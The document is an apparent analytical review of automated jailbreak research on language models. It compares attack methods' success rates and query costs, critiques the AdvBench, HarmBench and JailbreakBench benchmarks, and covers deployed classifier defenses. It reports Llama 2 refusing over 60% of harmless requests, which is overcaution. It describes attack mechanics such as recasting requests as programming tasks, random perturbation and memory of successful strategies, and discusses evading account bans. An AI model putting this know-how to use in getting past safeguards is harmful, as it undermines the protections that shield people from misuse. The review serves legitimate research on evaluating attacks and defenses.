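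The GAP in this comparison may also differ from the published one. Zhang and colleagues began evaluating it only after its shared context had stabilized, which suggests that the context carried over between goals, unlike in the published algorithm. TAP had the small tree, which holds only 68 attempts, and the first version's success curves do end at 68.

### Testing a lead on the same goals

Every method faced the same goals, so two methods can be compared goal by goal as well as by their totals. The McNemar test uses only the goals where one method succeeded and the other failed. If the methods were equally good, each of these goals would be equally likely to favor either one. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

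Take MemoAttack and GAP on Kimi K2.5, with 48 and 43 goals. MemoAttack missed only two goals, so GAP can have won at most two of the disagreements. That leaves three possibilities:

| Achieved by MemoAttack only | Achieved by GAP only | Chance of a result this lopsided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 18.0% |

With any of these splits, this row alone doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. On MiniMax M2.5, MemoAttack achieved all 50 goals and GAP missed nine, so the split must be 9 to 0. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur 0.4% of the time.

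The revision's comparison uses three times as many goals and is clearly stronger evidence. MemoAttack led by at least 10 percentage points on every target, or 15 of 150 goals, and missed at most ten goals. In the least favorable split that fits these numbers, MemoAttack alone succeeds on 25 goals and the other method alone succeeds on 10. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a 1.7% chance of occurring. This test assumes that goals are independent, which isn't quite true of a method that learns as it goes.

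### Three ways to average the cost

The "mean attempts" in the main table cover only the goals that each method achieved. That makes a method look cheap if it succeeds on easy goals and fails on the rest. An average over all goals avoids this by charging each failure the full budget. Counting every failure as 80 attempts, the first version's results give:

| Method | Mean over own successes | Mean over all goals |
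| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 22.0 | 34.3 |
| GAP | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| MemoAttack | 7.4 | 8.9 |

MemoAttack saves 46% over GAP by the first measure (the figure in the paper's abstract) and 66% by the second. The methods rank in the same order in both columns.

He et al. ran Best-of-N and AutoDAN-Turbo against gpt-oss-120b with up to 100 queries per goal. Best-of-N succeeded on 71% of goals and averaged 60.9 queries over all goals, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 16% and averaged 89.4. Excluding failed goals, the averages fall to about 45 queries for Best-of-N and 34 for AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo looks more efficient by that measure only because it succeeded on so few goals, and those took few queries to jailbreak.

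The average over all goals has a weakness too, because it depends on the attempt limit. If the limit were 200 instead of 80, each failure would count as 200 attempts, and the weaker methods would look worse even though they hadn't changed.

A third option is to compare two methods only on the goals that both achieved. This holds difficulty constant but ignores the hard goals that only the better method achieved. For MiniMax M2.5, the published totals are enough to put an upper limit on MemoAttack's average for the shared goals. MemoAttack achieved all 50 goals in 394 attempts, while GAP achieved 41, averaging 11.05 attempts on each. MemoAttack made at least one attempt on each of the nine goals that GAP missed, which leaves at most 385 attempts for the 41 shared goals, or 9.4 per goal. The real average is probably lower, since MemoAttack is likely to have needed more than one attempt on goals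 that GAP missed. MemoAttack therefore needed fewer attempts on the shared goals too, though the reduction may be smaller than the headline figure.

These averages exclude preparation. Zhang and colleagues measured AutoDAN-Turbo after its warm-up, GAP after its context had settled and MemoAttack after it had built its first memory units. MemoAttack's long run had a warm-up of 1,145 attempts. Including that many in a 50-goal evaluation would raise MemoAttack's average over all goals from 9 to about 32, above GAP's 26. But GAP's preparation would also have to be counted, so this doesn't reverse the ranking.

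### Attempts, queries and tokens

Zhang and colleagues report average attempts, while He and colleagues report average queries. If a filter rejects a quarter of MemoAttack's candidates, the method's 7.4 attempts amount to about 5.5 queries. He and colleagues count every separately generated reply as a query, including refusals, blocked responses and replies during a warm-up.

Query counts leave out the calls a method makes to its own attacker model. With a limit of 20 queries per goal, TAP made an average of 50 attacker calls, so it wrote at least two and a half candidates for each one it sent. Best-of-N made no attacker calls. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and then embeds it in another task, made about 19. Most of ReNeLLM's calls come from a check on its own drafts, which can force several rewrites before it sends a query.

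In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks that use an attacker model kept both target queries and attacker-model calls low. ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest queries to reach a given success rate, while PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more queries but far fewer attacker calls. The better choice depends on which of the two the tester most needs to limit. An attacker whose account could be suspended after too many refusals would probably choose ReNeLLM and accept the extra rewriting.

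Token counts reflect monetary cost better than attempt counts do, because providers generally charge by the amount of text. For example, if one method makes 10 attempts and sends its attacker model 6,000 tokens each time, it sends 60,000 tokens in total, while a method that makes 20 attempts with 2,000 tokens each sends only 40,000. MemoAttack's advantage in tokens could similarly be smaller than its advantage in attempts, because it gives its attacker model strategy descriptions and earlier prompts along with the goal.

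Replies also vary in length. He and colleagues allowed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, 3,072 tokens per reply and other models 1,024, so one query can use three times as many tokens as another. They acknowledge that counting queries ignores this difference and the human effort of writing templates. *SoK* (2026), a broad review of jailbreak attacks and defenses, instead measures the tokens and seconds each attack takes on Llama 3 8B.

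### How far a 50-goal result can vary

Even with identical settings, a success rate depends on which goals the researchers happened to pick. If the true rate is $p$ and goals are independent, the standard deviation of the measured rate on 50 goals is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}.$$

For TAP, with $p$ around 0.45, this spread is 7 percentage points. The formula's maximum is 7.1 points, at $p = 0.5$, so the choice of goals alone can't produce a larger spread.

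In the revision of Zhang and colleagues' paper, TAP's standard deviation across random splits of 50 goals was about 23 points, more than three times what the formula predicts. Near-duplicate requests in AdvBench are unlikely to explain this, because a random split would scatter them. Ordinary randomness in the attacker model's drafts or the target's replies is also an unlikely explanation, because the formula already accounts for it as long as it affects each goal separately.

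The remaining explanation is that something affected many goals in the same split at once. The provider of a hosted model might have changed the model or its filter between runs, or a batch of calls might have failed and been scored as refusals. The figures don't show which of these happened, if either did.

If a spread of 23 points is typical for TAP, a result of 45% on a single 50-goal run would fit a long-run success rate anywhere from almost nothing to 90%. Averaging three such splits still leaves a standard error of about 13 points, compared with the 4 expected from 150 goals. TAP trails far enough behind that it probably does rank last, but its exact success rate is uncertain.

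The paired comparison between methods is still valid if the disturbance affected all of them, as when the target was easier to attack on one day and every method ran that day. If the methods ran weeks apart, the disturbance could create or hide a lead. Running the methods side by side, goal by goal, would guard against this without extra queries. Repeating the whole evaluation on another day would show how large the problem is.

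### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper reported an average success rate of 98.00% and a lead of 16.67 points. The revision has three times as many goals and more modest numbers:

| | First version | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals per target | 50 | 150 |
| MiniMax model | M2.5 | M2.1 |
| MemoAttack's success rate | 96% to 100% | 93.33% to 96.67% |
| Lead over the next-best method | 16.67 points (all targets together) | 10 to 12 points |
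| Tests with parts removed | Kimi K2.5, 72 goals | Qwen3.5, 150 goals |
| Success rate without memory in those tests | 81.94% | 72.00% |
| Target named for the 232-goal log | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |

Part of the drop comes from how the first version calculated the lead, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that the first results were wrong. The 16.67 points were MemoAttack's lead over GAP on all targets together, although AutoDAN-Turbo was the stronger rival on Qwen3.5. Against the best rival on each target, MemoAttack's leads in the first version were 10, 18 and 16 points, an average of 14.67.

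The other changes are about what one would expect from a small sample. MemoAttack's success rate on Kimi K2.5 fell from 96% to 95.33%. On Qwen3.5 it went from 49 of 50 goals to 140 of 150, a difference that could easily be chance. The 100% on MiniMax M2.5 was not strong evidence that the attack always works, because a perfect score on 50 goals is compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The revision used a different MiniMax model, so the two MiniMax results can't be compared directly.

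Removing memory lowered the success rate by 21 points in the revision, compared with 17 before. The larger drop may not mean that memory matters more, because the target and the number of goals both changed, and the version without memory had more room to fail on Qwen3.5. The four reduced versions rank in the same order in both experiments, which is some evidence that the parts matter in roughly the way Zhang and colleagues describe.

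The last row of the table is harder to explain because both versions give the same statistics for the log of MemoAttack's memory, down to the 1,366 selections and 602 deletions, but name different target models. One of the labels must be a mistake. The first version also describes the log as a merger of three interrupted runs, so its counts may not reflect how the memory would develop in a single continuous run. This doesn't affect the success rates, but it is unclear which model was so susceptible to the one family of strategies that accounted for more than half of the recorded successes.

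### A comparison with equal queries

He and colleagues tested TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo along with nine other attacks, though not GAP or MemoAttack. They used 200 HarmBench requests and five targets (two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o), and gave each search up to 100 queries per request. The attacker model was the small Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, was the judge. Among the results were:

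| Attack | Average ASR | Average queries over all goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 |

TAP beat AutoDAN-Turbo by 9 points in He and colleagues' comparison but lost by 34 in Zhang and colleagues' first comparison. Several differences could have contributed. He and colleagues gave TAP a wider and deeper tree. They also counted the warm-up queries AutoDAN-Turbo uses to fill its library toward its query budget, which the earlier comparison did not. A 7B attacker model may also be worse than a 480B one at applying a strategy from a short description. AutoDAN-Turbo struggled with the uniform refusals of the gpt-oss models, but this explains only part of the 9-point gap, since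 TAP still leads by about 6 points on the other three targets.

Whether a strategy library beats plain tree search depends on who has to build the library and which attacker model uses it. Zhang and colleagues' ranking applies to a tester with a strong attacker model and many goals that can share the warm-up.

The two attacks without an attacker model did surprisingly well. CodeAttack, which uses eight fixed templates to present the request as a programming task, beat every search method in the table except ReNeLLM. Best-of-N, which changes the text at random, came third, but its rank depends heavily on the query budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100, so a paper could truthfully report either attack as the stronger one depending on the budget it chose.

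### Results on newer commercial models

He and colleagues also ran four of the existing attacks against GPT-5, released in 2025, and two models from February 2026. They allowed 20 queries for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the top score counted as success:

| Target | Best-of-N | CodeAttack | TAP | ReNeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 33% | 50% | 31% |
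| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 11% | 12% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 11% | 43% | 21% |

The simple attacks that succeeded on the older and open models mostly failed here, possibly because developers have trained newer models against well-known disguises such as CodeAttack's. Best-of-N also had far too few tries, with 20 instead of the hundreds or thousands it relies on. On the two gpt-oss models, which appear in both experiments, Best-of-N's success rates fell from 92% and 71% to 33% and 36%, while TAP's rose slightly even with a fifth of the queries. The requests and the judge also changed, so the budget may not fully explain the drop.

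TAP and ReNeLLM have almost the same average success rate across the three commercial models, 35.0% and 35.3%, but their results on individual models differ widely. ReNeLLM's success rate was more than four times TAP's on Gemini, while TAP's was about twice ReNeLLM's on Claude. An evaluator would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the safest of the three after running only TAP, but the least safe after running only ReNeLLM. Reporting the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded would avoid both mistakes. From these figures, that share is at least 50% for GPT-5, 54% for Gemini and 43% for Claude.

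The strict threshold also hides some partial failures. For each request, He and colleagues used the StrongREJECT instructions to grade the first successful reply, or the last reply if none succeeded. TAP's average against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.584 out of 1. Even if all 43 successes had earned a perfect score, the other 57 replies would have to average 0.27, so many of them can't have been refusals.

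A well-equipped attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than these with the same methods. The attacker model had only 7 billion parameters and dated from 2024, and a stronger one can make a large difference, as it did for GoAT. TAP also had only 20 queries here, fewer than it averaged against GPT-4 in its original tests. He and colleagues repeated their main comparison with a second attacker model, Mistral 7B, but it was about the same size, so the effect of using a much larger one wasn't tested.

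## What AdvBench results can and cannot show

A success rate also depends on which requests are used in the test. Zhang and colleagues tested MemoAttack only on AdvBench, and most of the per-goal searches have AdvBench results too. According to *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a 50-request subset of AdvBench is still the most common benchmark in black-box jailbreak research. Zou and colleagues built the original list in 2023 to test GCG, a white-box attack.

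### What the list contains

Black-box studies use AdvBench's list of harmful requests, each written as an instruction. The GCG paper reports 500 requests, but the released file has 520 (*SEMA*, 2026). The themes include violence, threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. An attack succeeds if the target makes a reasonable attempt to comply with the request.

Each request comes with a target opening, a short sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. GCG needs a target opening because it searches for a suffix that makes the opening more likely. The openings add no harmful information to the requests, and *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) makes the same point about similar examples.

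AdvBench also has a set of harmful strings, 500 in the original paper and 574 in the release, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). The strings average 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the target outputs the exact string. This tests fine control over the output, which is a different task from getting the target to answer a request.

Zou and colleagues wrote only 50 example requests themselves. In each round, they showed five of these, chosen at random, to an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna and had it write ten more. Producing 500 requests this way takes about 50 rounds, so each hand-written example would have appeared about five times. This reuse probably helps explain why the list has many variations on the same ideas.

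Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on a subset of 50 AdvBench requests, citing the many duplicates in the full list. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues used the same 50 for GoAT so they could compare it with PAIR and TAP. They count 32 categories in the subset, which leaves fewer than two requests per category on average, too few to give a success rate for any one kind of harm.

Not every paper that tests on 50 AdvBench requests uses this subset. In their revision, Zhang and colleagues shuffled all 520 requests and took three groups of 50, so their test goals can include the near-duplicates that Chao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

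### Faults in the requests

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that AdvBench contains several dozen equivalent requests, which gives some ideas extra weight in the success rate. If 26 of the 520 requests were for the same thing, a single prompt that worked on all of them would add 5 percentage points to that rate.

The same thesis found requests that are impossible to fulfill. A strict judge should never accept any reply to these, but a lenient one may accept a reply that just goes along with the request. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* reports that other requests are too vague. If a request names no specific subject or victim, a generic reply can count as a success even though it would help nobody.

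The requests are also bluntly worded. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) describes them as direct imperatives, and most make the harmful purpose obvious. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the unaltered requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 complied with none.

Some of those refusals seem to have depended more on the wording than the content. One of the GCG paper's authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. A model that refuses AdvBench's requests as written may therefore still answer the same questions in more ordinary language. *Behind the Mask* (2025) tests for this with requests that hide the harmful purpose inside a routine technical design task.

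### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench, from 2024, has about 400 text requests and covers more kinds of harm than AdvBench, including chemical and biological threats and copyright violations. Some requests include a passage of context. The requests are split into 80 for validation and 320 for testing, so researchers can tune an attack on one set and report results on the other.

Many studies don't use HarmBench this way, so two "HarmBench" success rates can come from quite different lists of requests. AutoDAN-Turbo learned from all 400 requests and was then tested on the same 400. *SEMA* leaves out the copyright and contextual requests, following Hughes and colleagues, who used 159 requests for Best-of-N. *For Research Purpose Only* evaluates its attack on the 80 validation requests.

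*JailbreakBench* has only 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Its developers took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and an earlier competition, and wrote the other 55%. They made sure that each request was unique and that a written reply could fulfill it. They also wrote a harmless request on the same topic for each one, whereas AdvBench has no harmless requests. *Behind the Mask* finds that JailbreakBench's harmful requests, like AdvBench's, often ask directly for harmful content.

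Because the sources are labeled, JailbreakBench offers a rough check on whether AdvBench's requests are easier. Its developers ran four attacks on four models from 2023 and early 2024. These are some of the success rates:

| Attack and target | 18 from AdvBench | 27 from HarmBench and the competition | 55 new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 83% | 81% | 58% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 83% | 78% | 80% |
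| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% | 65% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 28% | 44% | 31% |

The success rate was higher on the AdvBench requests than on the new ones in ten of the 16 combinations of attack and target, lower in two and the same in four. AdvBench's requests are probably a little easier, but the evidence is weak because one request out of 18 changes the success rate by almost 6 percentage points, and the same 18 AdvBench requests appear in every comparison. The developers think the differences come mostly from the mix of topics. They also picked these 18 for quality, so results on the rest of AdvBench could differ.

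The shared requests cause a problem when researchers use one benchmark to test what a program learned on another. Wang and colleagues filled JailExpert's store with attacks on JailbreakBench requests and then tested it partly on AdvBench. Up to 18 AdvBench requests could have been in both the store and the test.

### When warm-up and test goals overlap

Near-duplicates matter more for an attack with a memory, because the program can learn from one copy and then be tested on another. Zhang and colleagues used the first 100 requests of their shuffled list for MemoAttack's warm-up and the next 150 for the main test. No request is in both sets, but a random shuffle can put one near-duplicate in the warm-up and another in the test.

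Suppose a test request has $k$ near-duplicates elsewhere in AdvBench, and the program has already worked on $m$ of the other 519 requests. The chance that it has seen at least one of the near-duplicates is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{519}\right)^k.$$

| Near-duplicates ($k$) | First test goal ($m = 100$) | After 200 test goals ($m = 300$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 66% | 99% |
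| 10 | 88% | over 99% |

The percentages in the first column are calculated as if the warm-up used all 100 requests. The warm-up actually stops after 50 successes, so the real chances may be lower at first, but they still rise as the run goes on.

MemoAttack strengthens the effect by favoring examples that resemble the current goal. If a selected unit contains a prompt for a near-duplicate of that goal, that prompt will tend to come first. ASTRA retrieves by request similarity, which favors near-duplicates in the same way.

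The tests of ASTRA and AutoDAN-Turbo didn't separate the topics used to build the strategy library from those used to measure success either. ASTRA builds its library from the same HarmBench goals used to measure its success rate. AutoDAN-Turbo did almost as well on four other collections of goals as on HarmBench, but those collections cover many of the same topics.

Zhang and colleagues define the pool of evaluation goals as positions 101 to 400 in the shuffled list, which is 300 requests, but MemoAttack's long run had 400 goals. AdvBench has 420 requests outside the warm-up, so they may have continued down the list. If they reused warm-up goals instead, part of the later fall in attempts would come from repetition.

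*SEMA* has a more obvious overlap between training and test data. It trains its attacker on a random 80% of AdvBench but, unless otherwise noted, reports success on all 520 requests to match its baselines. About 416 of those requests were therefore in the training set.

Overlap between AdvBench goals is a problem for some claims but not all. A tester who has to get through all of AdvBench saves time by reusing what worked on a near-duplicate. But a claim that an attack memory learns strategies that work on new kinds of request has to be tested on goals unlike those the memory was built from.

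### A split by topic

An experiment could separate these two effects by keeping the test goals fixed and changing only the warm-up:

1. Group near-duplicate requests, using embeddings to find likely matches and people to check them, then sort the groups into broad topics. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* mentions an existing division of AdvBench into eight categories, which could be a starting point.
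2. Choose test goals from one topic.
3. Run one warm-up on requests from the other topics only. Run a second warm-up of the same size in which some requests come from the test topic, including near-duplicates of the test goals.
4. Freeze both memories and attack the test goals with each, and once more with no memory. Freezing prevents one test goal from helping with the next.
5. Repeat with each topic as the test topic.

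Suppose the success rate is 70% without memory, 80% after a warm-up on other topics and 92% after a warm-up that includes the test topic. Memory then adds up to 22 points, of which 10 carry over to new topics and 12 depend on having seen similar requests.

Shukla and colleagues tried a simpler version of this by testing on an unseen subject area, and success rates changed little. That is encouraging, but their program learned only which jailbreak to pick from a fixed list, while MemoAttack, ASTRA and AutoDAN-Turbo also store text from attacks on earlier requests.

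### Sampling error and the ceiling

Suppose an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 goals. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 goals, or 90%, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. With 135 successes on 150 goals, also 90%, the interval runs from 84.2% to 93.8%.

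These intervals assume that the goals are independent draws from a larger population of requests. Near-duplicates violate it. If 150 goals consisted of 50 groups of three, and each group always succeeded or failed together, the result would be no more precise than one from 50 goals. The intervals also don't account for judge errors, variation between runs, or relevant harms missing from the list.

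Comparisons get harder as success rates approach 100%. Suppose a new attack succeeds on every goal. The older attack's failures are then the only goals on which the two differ, and the McNemar test gives:

| Older attack's success rate | Chance of the result if the attacks are equally good, 50 goals | The same, 150 goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 88% | 3.1% | under 0.001% |
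| 90% | 6.3% | 0.006% |
| 96% | 50% | 3.1% |

With only 50 goals, the difference between a 100% and a 90% success rate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the PAIR paper, PAIR succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against Vicuna and GCG on 98%, a difference too small to rank them. On JailbreakBench, the same paper reports 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG, but PAIR used a different attacker model in that test. The JailbreakBench paper, which used another judge, reports 80% for GCG and 69% for PAIR. The two attacks differ more on this harder list, but which one does better depends on the rest of the setup.

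The last few goals may also be faulty. If two of 50 requests are impossible to fulfill, an attack can legitimately reach at most 96%, and a reported 100% must include at least two judge errors. Once several attacks are above 90%, the number of queries they need is usually more informative than the last few points of success rate.

### Does the target have a weakness?

One success, confirmed by a person who has checked the reply, is enough to show that a prompt can get past a model's refusals. The researcher doesn't need a large sample or a representative list of requests. AdvBench is well suited to this test, and because models rarely comply with its requests without an attack, the attack probably caused the success.

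An AdvBench result applies to one version of a model at one time. Zou and colleagues reported a 34.5% success rate on GPT-4 for suffixes developed on Vicuna. About two months later, *SmoothLLM* (2023) repeated the test and got 5.6%, probably because OpenAI had patched the model. The rate fell much less on GPT-3.5 (from 34.3% to 28.7%) and PaLM 2 (from 31.7% to 24.9%).

Failure to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence. It shows only that this search, with this budget, didn't find one on these requests.

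### Is one attack better than another?

AdvBench can give good evidence here, if both attacks face the same goals under the same conditions. Many faults in the list then affect both attacks, and researchers can count the goals on which only one succeeds. In the revised MemoAttack paper, the counts against the best rival on each target were:

| Target | Best rival | Only MemoAttack succeeded | Only the rival succeeded |
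| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | GAP | 16 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | GAP | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 23 | 5 |

If the attacks were equally good and the goals independent, each of these splits would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Near-duplicate goals weaken this evidence somewhat, but the splits are lopsided enough that MemoAttack's lead on AdvBench is hard to doubt.

A lead on AdvBench may not hold on other requests. In JailbreakBench's results, PAIR and GCG tie at 83% on the requests taken from AdvBench, but GCG leads by 22 points on the new requests. Near-duplicate requests in AdvBench could also favor MemoAttack over a rival that makes less use of earlier goals, and comparing both methods on the same goals doesn't remove that advantage.

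### Is one model safer than another?

A low attack success rate can mean that a model recognizes harmful requests, or that it refuses too much. AdvBench results can't show which, because the benchmark has no harmless requests, as *SmoothLLM* notes. On JailbreakBench, PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 but succeeded on 69% of requests against Vicuna. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of those harmless requests are borderline, but Llama 2's apparent safety clearly came with excessive refusals.

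Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and that researchers increasingly question this. They also recommend specifying which distribution of requests a success rate is meant to describe. AdvBench wasn't sampled from what people ask models to do, or weighted by how much damage an answer could cause.

The mix of topics can decide which model looks safer. Suppose attacks on model A succeed for 20% of hacking requests and 60% of fraud requests, while attacks on model B succeed for 40% of both:

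| Mix of requests | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% hacking, 20% fraud | 28% | 40% |
| Half and half | 40% | 40% |
| 20% hacking, 80% fraud | 52% | 40% |

AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so developers can train models to refuse its requests or close variations on them. If attacks succeed less often on a newer model than on an older one, such training could be part of the reason. Testing both models on private requests about the same topics would show how much of the difference comes from it.

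### Do the answers enable harm?

Zou and colleagues count a reasonable attempt as a success because models differ in their ability to give correct instructions. This definition is sensible for a test of refusals. To enable harm, an answer must also be accurate and complete enough to use, and must give someone help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Many evaluations limit replies to a length that is enough to see that the model has started to comply but rarely enough for detailed instructions. Chao and colleagues limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, roughly 100 words, in PAIR's main tests, and JailbreakBench uses the same limit by default. *SEMA* allows 300 to 1,000 tokens per reply, depending on the model.

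The modest StrongREJECT grades for AutoDAN-Turbo and MAJIC suggest that many jailbroken answers are incomplete. But the grades are poor evidence of whether the answers are accurate, because StrongREJECT doesn't test whether the instructions in a reply work.

Researchers could measure accuracy without producing anything dangerous by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless technical questions with known answers. If a model gets 80% right when asked plainly and 50% when the question is inside a jailbreak, the jailbreak makes its answers worse. To find out whether the model knows the answers to harmful questions, experts would still have to check the harmful replies, under suitable security.

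JailbreakBench argues that search engines already provide most of the information requested in the benchmark. This was a reasonable defense of publishing jailbreaks for those requests in 2024, but it doesn't extend to every request. A model can adapt information to someone's situation and correct their mistakes, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2023. The same success rate on AdvBench could therefore mean more potential harm now than it did then. Measuring the difference would require comparing what people can do with a jailbroken model to what they can do with a search engine alone.

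### Reasons to keep using AdvBench

The 50-request subset lets researchers compare new results with results going back to 2023. If a new study runs PAIR or TAP on the subset with the original settings and gets a very different result on the same model, something in the setup has probably changed. Such problems would be harder to notice if every paper used a new list.

The 50-goal subset also takes fewer attempts to run. At 80 attempts per goal, it needs at most 4,000, while all 520 goals need up to 41,600. Small academic groups can manage the smaller number and use the attempts they save to repeat a run or test more targets. *For Research Purpose Only* keeps the subset for its main comparisons and adds HarmBench's 80 validation requests to check whether its conclusions hold elsewhere.

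For attacks with memory, the subset is a better test list than a random sample of all 520 requests because it has fewer near-duplicates. Warm-up requests should then come from other topics, and the paper should list the identifiers of both sets so that others can check for overlap.

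## Attack search against deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far attack a model with little around it. A company that serves a model to the public usually adds other safeguards, and each of them interferes with a particular part of the search:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it disturbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models screen prompts and replies and block harmful ones | Feedback |
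| Rate limits | The service caps how many requests an account can send in a given time | Budget |
| Account monitoring and bans | The company looks for patterns of violations and suspends accounts | Budget |
| Updates | The developer retrains the model or its classifiers after learning of new attacks | Shelf life of stored strategies |

A classifier disrupts the search's feedback because it can replace a partial answer that would have scored 4 with a block that scores 1. The search then has no near misses to build on, as with uniform refusals, and MemoAttack's records fill up with identical failures.

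Account bans limit how many blocked prompts an attacker can send. Suppose a service suspended an account after 20 of them. TAP averaged 116 queries per goal against Claude 3 Opus, so many of its searches would end in a suspension. An attack that averages seven queries per success would achieve about three goals first. The success rate after the first few queries therefore matters more on a deployed service than the final rate after 80 or 100.

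Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the accounts responsible. But evidence on how much bans and rate limits reduce successful attacks is much more limited than evidence on classifiers.

### What classifiers achieve

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic developed against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The output classifier scores a reply while the model is writing it and can stop it partway.

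Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to 405 invited testers, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype guarded by classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a domain. No tester got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version. In automated tests on jailbreaks it hadn't seen, this version refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

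One tester seemed to have succeeded against the prototype. The cause was a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, which is a good reason to test the whole service.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four generations of the system. They counted an attack as a serious break if it answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half of an unprotected model's detail:

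| System | Queries from testers | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first screen, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed far less computation than the others. The table is weaker evidence that it is harder to break. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 breaks, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

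The table shows only 21 breaks in almost 1.7 million queries. However, experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system.

Jailbreaks that get past classifiers can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with harmless multiple-choice science questions, each with four options. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

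### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Developers and government testers often measure how many hours a skilled person needs to get past a system's safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got past them on all eight, after an average of 50 hours each.

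Even the people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. Success on one request was therefore a poor predictor of success on the whole set, and a strategy that had worked repeatedly still needed adapting. On AdvBench, a stored strategy often works on a new goal within a few attempts, which may make reuse look easier than it is against strong classifiers.

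Participants in the challenge had an advantage over real attackers because they received feedback from a grader on how complete their answers were. But the classifiers Anthropic deployed are smaller than those in the challenge and have a lower target for wrongly blocked requests, so they may be easier to get past.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports a similar difference in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, with the team taking about 10 minutes to break the first model and over seven hours to break the second. The team used a public attack it already knew on the first model, so much of the difference comes from reusing a known attack rather than having to find a new one.

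The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had concentrated their safeguards on a narrow set of dangerous requests, and most of AdvBench falls outside that set. A high AdvBench success rate on a deployed service may therefore be weak evidence about its best-defended areas.

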